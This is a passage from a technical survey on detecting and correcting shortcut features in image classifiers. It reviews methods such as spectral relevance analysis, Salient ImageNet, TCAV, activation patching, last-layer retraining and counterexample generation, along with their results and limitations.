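Lapuschkin and colleagues first noticed the source tag on horse photographs by looking at relevance maps one at a time. Their second method, spectral relevance analysis, leaves a person with only a few groups of maps to look at:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to a small common size.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few links between them.
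4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. Three completely separate groups would give three eigenvalues of zero and then a jump to the fourth.
5. Inspect each group and decide what its pictures have in common.

Grouping the relevance maps for the older of the two horse classifiers gave four groups. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another it lay on wooden hurdles and other riding scenery. In the other two it lay on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The tag probably formed two groups because shrinking the maps to a common format puts it in a different place for each picture shape. If so, the method works best for cues with a fixed position. A dog's collar moves with the dog, so its relevance might never form a separate group.

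The analysis also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, whose classification of horses had looked sound. The network accepts only square pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the photographs at the edges. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to identify them. The researchers had already inspected relevance maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which supports the finding.

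People have to decide whether a group reflects a spurious feature, since a separate group shows only that the classifier treats some pictures differently. A classifier that recognizes some ships by their sails and others by their wheelhouses could also produce two groups, both harmless. Lapuschkin and colleagues do not count the harmless groups or estimate how many shortcuts fail to form a separate group.

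### Features that go with errors

Another way to search for shortcuts is to start from the classifier's errors. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called Barlow, which looks for features whose presence or absence is correlated with wrong answers. Barlow takes these features from a second network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because its units are easier to visualize. Altering an image to activate one of these units more strongly makes recognizable things appear, such as a monkey's limbs and tail, while the same procedure on an ordinary network produces faint noise.

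For each class, they keep the 20 units that carry the most information about whether the classifier under study is right. They then fit a decision tree, at most three splits deep, to predict the classifier's errors. In their experiments, a branch counted as a finding if its error rate was more than 10 percentage points above the class average and it held more than 20% of the errors.

An ordinary ResNet-50, for example, misclassified 30.9% of all purse photographs, but 41.8% of those in which a "buckle" unit was weakly active. A buckle is part of a purse, so Singla and colleagues call this feature overemphasized rather than spurious. Barlow cannot make that distinction, so the user has to recognize the feature and then decide. In a trial, 14 machine-learning practitioners each inspected two classes, and four of them could not describe the features for one of their classes.

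One finding resembles the imagined example of the red collar. When the classifier answered "Rhodesian ridgeback", it was wrong 20.9% of the time overall, but 31.8% of the time when a "dog collar" unit was only weakly active. Singla and colleagues read this as a spurious correlation that affects the classifier. But it is better evidence about the photographs than about the classifier, because the same pattern would appear if the classifier ignored collars, as long as real ridgebacks wore them more often than the dogs it mistakes for ridgebacks.

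Barlow also works only when the classifier makes errors. If every photograph of a class contains the shortcut, the classifier gets them all right and the tree has no errors to predict.

### Marking the main features of each class

To avoid this blind spot, *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) ranked units by importance instead of by their link to errors. A unit's importance for a class is its average activation on pictures that the network assigns to the class, multiplied by its weight in the class score. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, Singla and Feizi took the five most important units, again from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Five online workers saw each unit's top five pictures, with heatmaps and altered versions, and said whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most workers chose a separate object or the background, the unit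 counted as spurious for that class.

Of the 1,160 units, 160 were spurious, affecting 93 of the 232 classes (40%). For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were spurious. These classes came from those that were easiest or hardest for several networks, so the 40% figure need not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

Singla and Feizi then checked whether a unit's meaning carried over to more pictures. Workers looked at the 65 photographs of the class that activated the unit most, and compared the top five with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 spurious units (95%), most workers saw the same feature in both groups. This measures how consistent the units are, but there is no reference answer for checking how often the label "spurious" was correct.

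They also tested other networks by adding noise to the regions the units had marked. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognized 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the proper regions, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, the drop for some spurious region exceeded the drop for some proper region by at least 20 points. This criterion is lenient because it compares the most damaging spurious region with the least damaging proper one. Over all classes, noise in the two kinds of region lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

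The search missed some features. Spurious units were more common at ranks four and five than at the top, so checking lower ranks would probably have revealed more. Singla and Feizi also warn that heatmaps may not reveal cues without a particular location, such as a person's gender.

### Features that vary within a class

A feature can have a low average importance and still determine some of the classifier's answers. Suppose 15% of photographs show a bird feeder, which adds 4 to the "hummingbird" score, and green feathers add 1 in every photograph. The feeder contributes 0.6 on average, so it ranks below the feathers. But the variance of the feeder's contribution is 0.15 × 0.85 × 4² ≈ 2, while the variance of the feathers' contribution is zero.

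Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore looked for directions of high variance. For class $k$, they multiplied each activation in the last internal representation by its weight in the class score, which gives a list of contributions $\psi_k(x)$ for each picture $x$. They then ran principal component analysis on these lists over the training pictures of the class. The class score splits exactly into one term per component, plus a constant:

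$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + c_k, \qquad \alpha_l(x) = (\mathbf{1} \cdot v_l)\; v_l \cdot \big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big)$$

Here $v_l$ is the direction of component $l$, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones and $\bar\psi_k$ is the average list for the class. For each of the 128 components with the most variance, they started from a plain grey image and altered it to raise $\alpha_l$. They kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently.

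A machine-learning researcher then looked at these ten components for every ImageNet class. A component counted as spurious if the altered grey image mainly showed something other than the class object, the top five training pictures all contained that thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. The researcher found 337 spurious components in about 13 hours. A second person reviewed these and rejected 15.

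| Search | Classes | Features per class | Marked spurious | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | 232 | 5 | 160 | 93 |
| The same approach on all of ImageNet | 1,000 | 5 | 630 | 357 |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 1,000 | 10 | 322 | 233 |

The last search inspected twice as many features as the one above it but marked about half as many, mainly because Neuhaus and colleagues wanted only harmful features, which they define as those that can trigger the class without the object. The 15 rejections give some idea of the number of false alarms, but the second person did not review the components that the first had not marked, so there is no matching figure for misses. Each search can miss what the other finds. The earlier one did not mark the feeder for "hummingbird" and found no spurious features for "freight car" or "koala", while the later one found graffiti for "freight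 car" and plants for "koala". Principal component analysis, in turn, misses a cue that contributes equally to every picture of a class, because such a cue has no variance and disappears into the constant $c_k$.

The best evidence that these features matter comes from real photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues ranked nine million pictures from a public collection by $\alpha_l$ and looked for ones that showed the feature without the object. They found graffiti with no freight car and bees at a feeder with no hummingbird. Four different networks still labelled these pictures "freight car" and "hummingbird". Bees are also an ImageNet class, so the feeder outweighed an object that the networks could have labelled correctly.

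They then built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 such pictures for each of 100 features. The score is an AUC that compares a network's confidence on these pictures with its confidence on real pictures of the class. The adversarially trained network used in the search averaged 0.630. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes reached 0.850, and one first trained on a larger version of ImageNet reached 0.917. The larger version has separate classes for bird feeders and flags, so training on it rewards a network for distinguishing bird feeders from hummingbirds and flags from flagpoles.

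The first network's very low score has two likely causes besides ordinary reliance on shortcuts. Adversarial training can itself increase reliance on backgrounds, as described earlier. The selection of pictures also put this network at a disadvantage, because it ranked the pictures and was one of the four networks used to filter them. At least two of the four had to misclassify a picture for it to be included. The first network's score is therefore not directly comparable with the others.

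### Shortcuts learned without labels

Many classifiers now consist of a small final layer on top of a representation that somebody else trained without class labels. A flaw in that representation can affect every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such flaws before choosing any class to explain. They took two pictures that the model represents as similar and calculated how much each pair of regions, one from each picture, contributed to the similarity.

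Kauffmann and colleagues first examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. They used it to build a detector of COVID-19 from chest X-rays, which came from a large older collection and a small recent one. The detector's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It made no errors on the older collection, but in the recent one it reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who did not have it. In pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients, they found that the similarity between PubMedCLIP's representations came largely from written annotations on both images. They could have found this without knowing which collection each X-ray came from.

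Kauffmann and colleagues found similar problems in general-purpose models. CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by the trucks themselves. In photographs of people holding fish, all three models responded to the people and hardly to the fish. The researchers blame the training tasks more than the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of one photograph, and a person in the middle is enough for that. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and writing and faces often help it do so.

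To check that these cues mattered, the researchers trained classifiers on each representation and changed the test pictures so that the cue no longer predicted the class. With a logo on every truck, the CLIP classifier's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. On fish photographs that all contained people, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins and from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR. A network trained with labels was generally more stable under the same changes, so it is less likely that accuracy fell because photographs with people are harder to classify.

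The researchers chose the pairs and judged the cues themselves, and they give no rate of false alarms or misses. "Spurious" is also less clearly defined here than elsewhere, because when a representation has no classes, there is no label to judge the cues against. For example, a representation that responds to people is useful for counting them. The more general fault is that the model hardly represents the fish, so a fish classifier built on it has little to use except the people.

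In a related test, Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which measures how much a photograph's pixels differ from those of defect-free products. The detector relied partly on a shortcut, fine-grained noise in the background. When they switched to a better method of resizing the photographs, the noise disappeared and the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%.

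### Replacing the human judge with a rule

All these searches end with a person looking at pictures. In September 2026, Chen, Li and Peng proposed a way to identify spurious features automatically in vision transformers (*"World Knowledge" in the Weights*). They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It represents each layer's input as a few active features, then uses those features and the ones from earlier layers to predict the output of part of the layer. Its weights are the same for every picture, so they give a general map, called a concept circuit, of which features feed into which others.

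For a class such as "freight car", Chen and colleagues find the feature that most influences the class score. For each feature that feeds into it, they then compare the connecting weight with how often the two features are active together in pictures of the class.

| | Often active together | Rarely active together |
|---|---|---|
| Large weight | causal | spurious |
| Small weight | not distinctive | (no label) |

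With this rule they found graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird". The only check they report on these discoveries is that both agree with the results of Neuhaus and colleagues. They also tested the circuits more generally. When they fixed the ten features with the largest weights at their average values, CLIP's accuracy on 50 classes fell from 60% to 22%, while fixing randomly chosen features did not reduce it. This shows that strongly connected features affect the output, but not that the rule separates proper features from spurious ones.

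There is good reason to doubt that the rule separates shortcuts from causal features. Most cows stand on grass, so a grass feature with a large weight would often be active together with the cow feature, and the rule would classify it as causal. Chen and colleagues combined pictures from three collections to reduce this problem, but cows stand on grass in most collections. The rule can also wrongly flag proper features that are rarely visible, such as a marking that shows only from one side. Chen and colleagues also warn that large weights between features that rarely occur together can be artefacts of how the network stores them. They correct for this when drawing the circuit, but a search for rare combinations still focuses on the cases where such artefacts are most likely.

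Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, replaced the judge with a rectangle. A vision transformer can process a picture with some of its patches missing, so they removed one of the 196 patches at a time and recorded the fall in confidence $\Delta_k$ for the correct class. ImageNet's bounding boxes then determined which patches belonged to the object:

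$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k \text{ outside the box}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k \text{ inside the box}} \Delta_k}$$

A value above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box. Over 26,317 photographs that all three models classified correctly, the average was 0.64 for a model trained with labels and 0.35 for DINO, which learned without labels. A third model, also trained without labels at first, averaged 0.68. In some of the photographs with the highest values, the most influential patch lay on a watermark.

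Kang and colleagues inspected several hundred photographs with high index values and found causes that make the index hard to interpret. Sometimes the box missed part of the object, the object was tiny, like a ping-pong ball, or two classes had almost identical pictures. They did not count how often each cause occurred, and they acknowledge that they have not validated the index against known spurious features. Small objects also raise the index simply because the maximum outside the box is taken over many patches and the maximum inside over few.

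The index can miss a shortcut inside the dog's box, such as a collar, because it counts the collar as part of the dog. It can also miss a shortcut that covers dozens of patches, such as a large meadow. Removing one patch leaves the rest, so each may seem unimportant even if the classifier relies heavily on the meadow.

### Searching with the outputs alone

Companies often offer classifiers as online services that return only probabilities. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, developed a search for this situation, which they published in March 2026:

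1. An image generator draws a picture from a short description.
2. The classifier returns its probability for the class under study.
3. One language model suggests how to change the description, given whether the probability is rising or falling and which descriptions have worked best.
4. A second language model rewrites the description, and the cycle repeats up to 1,000 times.

The result is a list of the words whose pictures most strongly activate the class. A ResNet-50's "snorkel" class responded to water, waves and sea animals. A vision transformer's "space bar" class responded to scenes of typing, whether or not the key was visible.

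"Space bar" also had five spurious features out of five in *Salient ImageNet*, and one of the three highest average M-TSI values for every model that Kang and colleagues tested. The agreement is reassuring but not fully independent, since Carnemolla and colleagues chose their 30 ImageNet classes with the help of *Salient ImageNet*. It may also reflect a problem with the class itself, because a space bar is a small part of a keyboard and ImageNet has a separate class for typewriter keyboards with nearly identical photographs.

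Carnemolla and colleagues could have counted hits and false alarms, because *Salient ImageNet* identifies spurious features for half of the 30 classes and none for the other half. They instead measured how closely each method's words resembled the class name. On the vision transformer, UNBOX scored 0.49, higher than three methods that had access to the model's internals, including CLIP-Dissect at 0.27. On the ResNet-50, UNBOX scored 0.64 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.77. As they point out, a low score can be a success, because an accurate description of a classifier that relies on water to recognize snorkels should not resemble "snorkel".

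In a more relevant test on Waterbirds, the discovered words were used to sort the training pictures into groups, and the classifier was then retrained to do well on every group. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the true groups were known. The words had evidently captured the background problem, although the search began from "a picture of a bird" and the retraining needed the training pictures.

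UNBOX has difficulty finding shortcuts that are hard to describe in words. It failed on "howler monkey", whose photographs often show dense foliage with subtle textures. The image generator can also mislead it by adding water to every picture of a snorkel. A person still has to decide which words are spurious, and Carnemolla and colleagues consulted heatmaps computed from the classifier's internals when they interpreted their examples.

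Inside access mainly makes the search for candidates faster and more systematic. Neuhaus and colleagues could rank a fixed set of components for each class and review all of ImageNet in two working days, while UNBOX takes about 15 seconds per cycle on two high-end processors, or up to four hours per class. UNBOX stops once ten pictures in a row receive the class label, so it may find one sufficient cue and miss a second. For the toy classifier with weights of 4 and 4, a search that started with pictures of cows would succeed immediately and never test the empty pasture. Knowing the component also allows a direct repair. Neuhaus and colleagues removed the positive contributions of spurious components from the class scores, which raised the AUC of their own network from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points. Stronger networks gained much less.

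Access to a classifier's internal representations is less useful once someone suspects a specific shortcut. For example, anyone who suspects that a classifier identifies hummingbirds by the feeder can submit a photograph of an empty feeder and check whether it is labeled "hummingbird".

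## Interventions that separate what is encoded from what is used

If a classifier labels a photo of an empty feeder "hummingbird", the error shows that it uses feeders, but not whether it also encodes hummingbirds. A researcher who finds a direction in the activations that closely tracks the expected feature may wrongly conclude that the classifier uses that direction to decide. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations, or the weights applied to them, and check how the output changes.

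### Two features and one weighted sum

Suppose a classifier tells water birds from land birds using two numbers. The object evidence $o$ is +1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird, and the background evidence $b$ is +1 for water and −1 for land. The classifier answers "water bird" when the score

$$s = 1.0\,o + 1.5\,b$$

is positive. As in Waterbirds, $b$ matches $o$ in 95% of images. The table shows the scores for water birds. Those for land birds are the same with the signs reversed.

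| Water birds | Share | Score | Score with $b$ set to 0 | Score with $o$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On water | 95% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| On land | 5% | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 |

A probe recovers $o$ perfectly and the classifier is 95% accurate, but it gets every mismatched image wrong because the background outweighs the bird. Setting $b$ to zero corrects all of these errors and causes no new ones. Setting $o$ to zero changes no answers, although $o$ contributes to every score. A researcher who checked only accuracy after each ablation would wrongly conclude that the classifier does not use $o$.

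Real networks can come close to this sum. Kirichenko and Izmailov found that class scores on Waterbirds are approximately the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. The larger weight on the less reliable cue is also realistic. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) uses experiments with altered backgrounds to show that a network's reliance on a cue depends on both how available the cue is and how well it predicts the label.

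### The TCAV score

TCAV tests whether a class score rises when the activations move slightly along a concept's direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start from a concept activation vector $\mathbf{v}$, the probe direction described earlier. Let $f(x)$ be a layer's activations for picture $x$, and let $h_k$ be the rest of the network, which computes the score of class $k$ from them. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is the slope along $\mathbf{v}$:

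$$S(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big) \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures $X_k$ for which this slope is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

A score of 0.9 for "striped" and the class "zebra" means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 90% of zebra pictures.

Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They train the vector many times, typically 500, against different batches of random pictures, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the test removed "dotted", which had a high score for zebras. The concepts that passed included "red" for fire engines, "arms" for dumbbells and "female" for aprons.

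Kim and colleagues also checked the TCAV scores against a separate measure of what a network relies on. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on these pictures, varying how reliable the captions were. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely followed this accuracy for cabs and cucumbers, the two classes Kim and colleagues report.

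The TCAV score counts only the sign of each slope, so a high score does not show that a concept matters much. In the worked example, the slope of the water bird score is 1.0 along $o$ and 1.5 along $b$ for every image, so both features get a TCAV score of 1. A feature with a weight of 0.001 would get the same score. If a network's last layer is a weighted sum, a concept's slope in the last internal representation is the same for every image, so a single run can only give a score of 0 or 1 there.

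The direction may also be wrong. Suppose the example pictures for "water bird" all show water, and the comparison pictures all show land birds on land. Bird type and background then separate the two sets equally well, so a linear probe will typically weight them equally. If a classifier uses only the background $b$, with the score $1.5\,b$, the slope of that score along the probe's direction is $1.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.06$. "Water bird" therefore gets a TCAV score of 1 although the classifier ignores the bird. Retraining the probe with new comparison pictures may not reveal the error, because the example pictures still all show water.

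Finally, a slope describes only very small changes. Suppose grass of strength $g$ adds $3\min(g, 1)$ to the "cow" score. In a picture with $g = 2$, slightly more or less grass does not change the score, so the slope is zero and TCAV does not count the picture. Removing the grass altogether would lower the score by 3, which ablation can detect because it makes the whole change.

### What to put in place of an ablated activation

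Ablation requires a replacement value, and zero is not always neutral. In the worked example, $b$ is +1 or −1 for every image, never zero. Setting it to zero causes no problem in the weighted sum, but it may in a real network. Suppose the network also contains a unit that computes $\max(0, 1 - |b|)$. This unit is inactive for every real image, so training has never adjusted its weight in the class score. Setting $b$ to zero activates the unit and changes the score for a reason unrelated to how the classifier processes photographs.

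Replacing $b$ with its average is the same as zeroing it if water and land are equally common, because the average is then zero. Taking $b$ from a randomly chosen image gives a realistic value, but accuracy falls to 50%, because the background determines every answer and now matches the bird only half the time. Zeroing $b$ raised accuracy to 100%. These results are compatible because zeroing measures how well the classifier would do without background evidence, while swapping measures how strongly the background controls its answers.

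Ablating units one at a time can also miss a cue that several units carry. Suppose four units each carry $b$ with a weight of 0.375. Zeroing any one of them leaves a combined weight of 1.125, which still exceeds the object's 1.0, so no answer changes. A researcher who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that none of the four units matters, though together they cause every error. The minimal sets of Canizales and colleagues, described earlier, address this problem if the vocabulary covers every copy of the cue.

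### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement from a second picture. The researcher runs a source picture and a target picture through the network, copies some of the source's activations into the target's run at the same layer, and lets the run continue:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t \quad \text{with} \quad h_{t,i} \leftarrow h_{s,i}$$

Here $h_s$ and $h_t$ are the layer's activations for the source and the target, and $i$ marks the ones to copy. If the output moves towards the source's output, the copied activations affect the answer. In the worked example, suppose the target is a water bird on water, with a score of 2.5, and the source is a land bird on land. Copying $b$ lowers the score to −0.5, which changes the answer, while copying $o$ lowers it to 0.5, which does not. Each copied value occurs in real pictures, but its combination with the target's other activations may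 be rare.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) used patching and probes to compare what a vision transformer encodes with what it uses. They trained the transformer to count up to ten black shapes on a grid, which it learned to do without errors. They then paired pictures that differed by one or more shapes and copied activations between them, either from the image patches that contained a shape or from the summary the network uses for its answer. They also trained probes to read the count from the same places.

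| Activations | Probe reads the count with over 90% accuracy | Copying changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with a shape | Final layers | Early and middle layers |
| Summary | Middle layers onwards | Final layers |

Patches in the final layers encode the count, but by then the network no longer uses them. The summary encodes the count by the middle layers, but copying it from one picture to another at that stage doesn't change the answer, perhaps because later layers are still adding to it. More surprisingly, probes could read the count only poorly from a shape's middle-layer activations, yet copying those activations from a picture with two shapes into a picture with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. The shape whose activations were copied was present in both pictures.

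A linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, so the probe's poor result does not prove that the information is absent. The information may also be incomplete, since copying the activations often failed to restore the full count in pictures with three or four shapes. Huang and Chang tested only one network on 20 pairs of very simple pictures, but their results are enough to show that a probe's accuracy at a layer is a poor guide to whether the network uses that layer's activations.

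Deepfake detectors, which classify faces as real or manipulated, provide a more realistic case. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) extracted 16 concepts from one detector and found that four barely affected its output. One of the four overlapped mainly with hair and another with the background. When they replaced the concept values in one image's representation with those from another image, the detector's prediction matched its prediction for the second image in 87% of cases. This is evidence that the detector uses the 16 concepts as a group, but it does not show which ones matter. They also corrected 99.8% of the detector's errors by adding or removing concepts, but this is weaker evidence because they chose the changes to produce the right answer.

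### Cues that stay in use after their removal

Patching can also show how far into the network a cue remains removable. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, paired each image with a copy that lacked one cue, such as the original background. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy. They measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

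$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x^{\setminus q})}$$

Here $z(x)$ is the score of the predicted class for the original image, $z(x^{\setminus q})$ is its score for the copy without cue $q$, and $z_l$ is its score after the replacement at layer $l$. Suppose the score is 8 with the cue and 2 without it. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 3, then $W_l = 5/6$, so the replacement removes most of the cue's effect. If a replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 7.5, then $W_l = 1/12$.

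Wang and Lu tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a similar dataset of cars with misleading scenes and accompanying objects. In 86 to 93% of the image pairs, $W_l$ fell to a low value and stayed there, typically from about 60% of the way through the network. In most pairs, the difference between the two runs had spread beyond the cue's location before this happened.

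"Removal" here means removing the cue from the activations at its original location. The earlier layers have already processed the cue, so the classifier can still use it afterward. Networks are built to combine information from different parts of a picture, and a proper feature would presumably spread in this way too. In Waterbirds, the cue is the entire background, so its late influence must come from the bird's locations or, in the transformer, from the summary.

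A test for a suspected shortcut can miss one that the classifier uses. For example, replacing the background's activations in a late layer may barely change the score, even if the classifier relies heavily on the background. Wang and Lu's Evidence Reset addresses this by choosing an earlier layer for each image and replacing the activations at the cue's location with ones predicted from the surroundings. Averaged over two networks, it raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. However, it needs an outline of the cue for every new image, so someone must already know what the cue is and where it is.

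### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and Izmailov call deep feature reweighting, changes weights instead of activations. After training a network normally, they replace its last layer and train only the new one, using held-out images in which every combination of class and background is equally common. In the worked example, $b$ does not help predict the class on such images, so training would push its weight towards zero and the prediction would depend on $o$.

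On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by the group sizes in the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a classifier stops using a cue that is usually right. The frozen layers did not change, so they must already have encoded the birds.

A second experiment supports this without retraining. Kirichenko and Izmailov trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of matching backgrounds, then tested them on images with ordinary backgrounds and images with plain grey ones.

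| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched birds recognized birds about as well as the others once the background was removed. The grey test is somewhat easier because it has two groups instead of four.

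All these networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may have encoded birds before they saw Waterbirds. Kirichenko and Izmailov therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures with a 0 or a 1 in the top half and something harder to classify in the bottom half. When the top half always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still classify the bottom half if it showed digits or clothes, but not reliably if it showed cars and trucks. An easy enough shortcut can evidently keep a network from learning the intended feature well.

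### What later work added

Some training methods use group labels from the start to raise accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether these methods produce better representations or only better last-layer weights. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with the leading group method. After their last layers were retrained, the ordinary model reached 91.1% and the group method's model 90%. The group method's advantage came almost entirely from how its last layer weighted the features.

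Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining had seemed to help even on unbalanced images. They varied the share of mismatched images in both training stages and found significant gains only when the second stage was better balanced than the first. Retraining therefore does not in itself favour proper features. This also explains why retraining failed without mismatched images in Roder and Schweighofer's tests. The representation may well have encoded the birds, but nothing in the data trained the new layer to favour them.

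Good worst-group accuracy does not guarantee that the shortcut is gone. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) studied a skin lesion classifier in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* Nearly half of the benign images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. To balance the groups for retraining and testing, they pasted patches onto some of the malignant images.

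| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before retraining. That group's accuracy improved by about 21 points. The usual definition picks the worst group again after retraining, which here is benign lesions without a patch, and the gain is then about 13 points. The retrained classifier is also much more accurate on images with patches, in both classes, possibly because pasted patches look different from real ones, which would give the new layer another shortcut to learn.

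Le and colleagues inspected single units and found that some responded to the lesion, some to the patch, and some to the lesion unless a patch was present, in which case they responded to the patch. A new last layer can only raise or lower the weight on the whole output of a unit that responds to both. If other units encode the lesion or the patch separately, a weighted combination of units may cancel the patch's contribution. Otherwise, the earlier layers have to change. The evidence about units comes from heatmaps of a few examples, and Le and colleagues warn that such heatmaps may be inaccurate.

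Wang and Lu's measurements also suggest that retraining leaves part of a shortcut in place. They compared each corrected prediction with the prediction for the image without its cue, on a scale where 0 means the cue has no remaining effect. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 0.89, last-layer retraining 0.61 and Evidence Reset 0.14. The scale is only approximate, because its definition implies that ordinary training, which applies no correction, should score 1.

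### Correcting a classifier with generated counterexamples

If the data contain too few mismatched images, an image generator can supply them. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use the classifier itself to determine which images it needs:

1. Take a training image and choose a class other than its label.
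2. Have the generator make small changes to the image until the classifier answers with the chosen class.
3. Show both versions to a teacher, who decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
4. If it has not, add the new image to the training set with the original label.
5. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

For example, suppose a classifier has learned to recognize smiles by a copyright tag, because the tag is more visible on pictures of smiling people. Even if nobody suspected the tag beforehand, the generator can change the classifier's prediction from "smiling" to "not smiling" by fading it. The teacher sees that the person is still smiling, and the edited image is added to the training set as a counterexample.

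Bender and colleagues tested this on five tasks. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut, a more lenient measure than worst-group accuracy. The third results column shows RR-ClArC, an earlier method that uses explanations to find and suppress a shortcut.

| Task (shortcut) | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | RR-ClArC | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
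| Brightness of a square | 51.1% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smile (copyright tag) | 51.3% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (sex) | 72.7% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital) | 55.3% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicle stage (size) | 65.9% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Counterexamples gave the best result on four tasks. Before the correction, the generator changed the classifier's answers by altering the tag or the size of the follicle. Afterwards, in the examples shown, it had to alter the mouth or the cells inside the follicle. This is direct evidence that what the classifier uses has changed, although the pictures were selected.

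The comparison with other methods is less clear than it looks in the table. The other methods received perfect group labels, which Bender and colleagues argue put their own method at a disadvantage. But in most of their experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation. Such a network has already learned much of what the correction is supposed to teach, and a developer who had one could use it as the classifier. A human teacher also improved the classifier in a smaller test on the squares, while a teacher who answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance.

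The method also depends heavily on the generator, because a generator that never alters the shortcut produces no counterexamples to it. With two older generators, accuracy on the squares did not improve, and none of the three alternatives helped on the tissue images.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares several ways of using explanations to guide training and finds that reliance on a shortcut is easiest to reduce when the shortcut can be isolated from the object. A red collar should be fairly easy, because a generator can remove it without changing the dog. Follicle size is harder, because the generator has to resize the follicle without altering the cells that determine its stage.

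## Tests of inspection methods against known answers

Researchers have applied most of the methods described so far to classifiers whose basis for decisions nobody knows for certain. If a method finds no shortcut in such a classifier, there may be none, or the method may have missed one. To test whether a method can find shortcuts, experimenters plant one in the training pictures, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and check whether the method detects it. The captioned zebras in the TCAV study were a small test of this kind. Later tests cover more methods, and some include classifiers without the shortcut to measure how often a method raises a false alarm.

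### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

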